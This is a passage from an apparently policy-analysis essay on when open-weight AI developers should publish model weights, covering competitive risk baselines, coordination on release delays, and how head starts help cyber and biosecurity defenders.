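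DeepSeek's tiers work similarly, since a rival's release can move a DeepSeek model down to the lowest tier, where the company doesn't require a red-line analysis.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that such comparisons can erode standards suddenly, when one defector leads many companies to relax their safeguards at once, or slowly, through increases in risk too small to notice. It is often hard to tell which comparison a company is making. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of older technology, such as 2023's, with one that includes the riskiest models now available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. In the table above, the older baseline would show the full 25 points.

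An absolute limit stops the ratchet because it doesn't change when a rival releases a model. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as such a limit if its staff checked them at every tier. The limit could still rise as defences improve, for example once most hospitals have fixed the kinds of flaw that the model exploits.

But an absolute limit works only if every developer able to exceed it complies. If C publishes a 75-point model anyway, A's 74-point model would add little risk, and A will lose customers for almost no public benefit if it holds back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards are clear but could handicap a developer when others go ahead with weaker safeguards, while relative standards permit "risk creep". It considers the choice between them unresolved.

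### Could a handful of companies agree to wait?

In late 2026 perhaps six companies could publish weights near the frontier: Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta. An agreement needs to include only the developers that would otherwise publish too early. In the example with A, B and C, A and B don't have to change anything to keep a 12-month gap, and C has to delay publishing by only three months.

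A promise to delay publication is also easy to check, since everyone can see when a company posts its weights. But a release cannot be undone, so the signatories would need to be very reliable. If each of six companies has an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that at least one does is 26%.

A longer delay requires more companies to sign the agreement. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes the rising cost of building the world's best model from the cost of matching a fixed level of ability, which falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Six companies might therefore hold back a dangerous capability for a year, but a three-year delay might need dozens of signatories, some of which don't exist yet. Bernardi, Mukobi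 and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise expect limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful restraint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controls on them took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, and were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent to uranium for training the best models, but restricting them is a poor way to stop a company from matching last year's models.

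The company most likely to break an agreement is one that has fallen behind. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival, or as little behind, as possible. A developer that opens its model gains outside contributions and a better reputation, but its rivals also gain, because they can study the model. Suppose a trailing developer is at 80 and the leader is at 100. If opening the trailing developer's model raises it to 83 and the leader to only 101, the gap shrinks from 20 to 18, so opening the model helps it. A leader has more to lose from opening its model, because its nearest rival might learn a great deal from it.

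Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that if everyone keeps their models closed, the trailing developers are most likely to defect. Their model includes only scientific progress and leaves out revenue, safety and punishment by other companies. Still, the result is a problem for an agreement, because a trailing developer that doesn't wait can determine the size of the gap, as C does in the example.

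Economists reach similar results when they add profit. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models (2025)* models two periods, and a developer that is certain to lose the second earns most by being as open as possible in the first. In *Open Sourcing GPTs (2025)*, a firm weighs faster technological growth against immediate income, and a larger quality lead over existing open models favours staying closed. This second result suggests that if the best open-weight developers hold back, every other company's lead over downloadable models grows, and so does its commercial reason to keep its own model closed. Restraint could then spread even among companies that don't care about safety, but one strong open release would reverse this by shrinking those leads.

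Norms have spread before without a formal agreement. Several groups followed OpenAI in withholding large language models in 2019. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes how a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material open to misuse, after publication of two studies that some people thought could help with bioweapons. If one journal rejected a paper for this reason, the researcher couldn't just take it to another journal in the group.

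Something similar may be starting among Chinese developers. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all announced limits on dangerous abilities or releases between October and December 2026, and DeepSeek took its red-line categories from someone else's framework. But so far developers have mostly adopted testing and the removal of abilities, which is a smaller sacrifice for a company than waiting. None of the three promised a minimum delay. In February 2026 *Beyond the Binary (2026)* found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly, and the new rules still measure different things.

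A conditional promise might be the easiest place to start. Each company could agree to hold back a model's weights for three months after it passes a shared threshold, unless another company publishes an equally dangerous model first. No company would then have to wait while a rival took its customers. One defector would end the delay for everyone, but that is already true today. A government could make the promise binding on its own companies, though the US and Chinese governments have announced no agreement on weights.

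### What defenders lose by waiting

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it for protection. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help investigate its break-in. According to Commey, the investigators used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, and running the model on their own machines kept the evidence private.

Commey's model gives conditions under which a delay hurts defenders more than attackers. Publishing a model raises a group's expected capability at time t by

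q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise get a substitute. A state intelligence agency has a high λ because it can steal weights or train its own model, while a small hospital has a low one.

In Commey's main example, skilled attackers would need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, and defenders about 1.43 years. If the model offers both groups the same capability, q, publishing it adds 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to the defenders'. Casual criminals with no other way to get that capability gain almost the full q. Publication therefore helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps casual criminals most. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm those criminals can do with the model.

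Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with ordinary safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders the model first in 31%, keeping it behind a controlled service in 18%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions to illustrate the mechanisms, so these percentages aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, the controlled service was best in 32%.

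In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about giving everyone the same model. In their game, a laboratory decides when to release a model, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or fix software flaws. The attacker only has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. Giving Mythos to the defender first lowered the frequency to 0.26.

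The defensive case for open weights is therefore strongest for models that are a little old. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the model had been public for only weeks, but it was months behind the best closed models and still good enough. Defenders can also get much of the benefit without a public download. Commey suggests that a hospital or an incident-response team could keep a vetted, unpublished model on its own machines, or that a closed provider could have an emergency mode for known responders. Small organisations would probably be the last to get either, but many couldn't run the largest open-weight models anyway. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3.

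### What a delay can buy

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and have limited time to prepare. Electricity and water companies could replace vulnerable systems, and software makers could build the new abilities into defensive tools. For biology, Toner suggests screening orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can scale up vaccine production quickly.

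Five or six months may be enough for some of this work. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model. In their game, the best head start for defenders with Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, roughly the time between Mythos 5 and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The exact figure means little, because it depends on an assumed cost of delay and on success rates they obtained by asking a language model to play five security experts. The game also includes only one laboratory, and if there were several, a rival's open release could end the head start early.

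Commey derives the chance that a defender has protection in place before either an attacker finds a substitute or the weights become public. It is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defender's rate of deployment, λ is the attacker's rate of finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. The table uses Commey's illustrative rate for attackers and treats the gap as the head start.

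| Average time the defender needs | 5-month gap | 9-month gap | 12-month gap | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 55% | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| 24 months | 16% | 23% | 26% | 34% |

A fast defender with a 5-month gap does better than a slow defender would if nobody ever published the weights. Lengthening the gap from 5 months to 12 helps both defenders, but much less than making the slow one fast. Buying new machines or training hospital staff can easily take two years, so for many organisations no plausible delay by open-weight developers will be long enough.

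Toner also recommends lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities before a frontier model has them. If evaluators can give three months' warning and the gap is five months, defenders have eight months to prepare. The warning adds as much time as a three-month delay by every open-weight developer would, without requiring any company to agree. Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.
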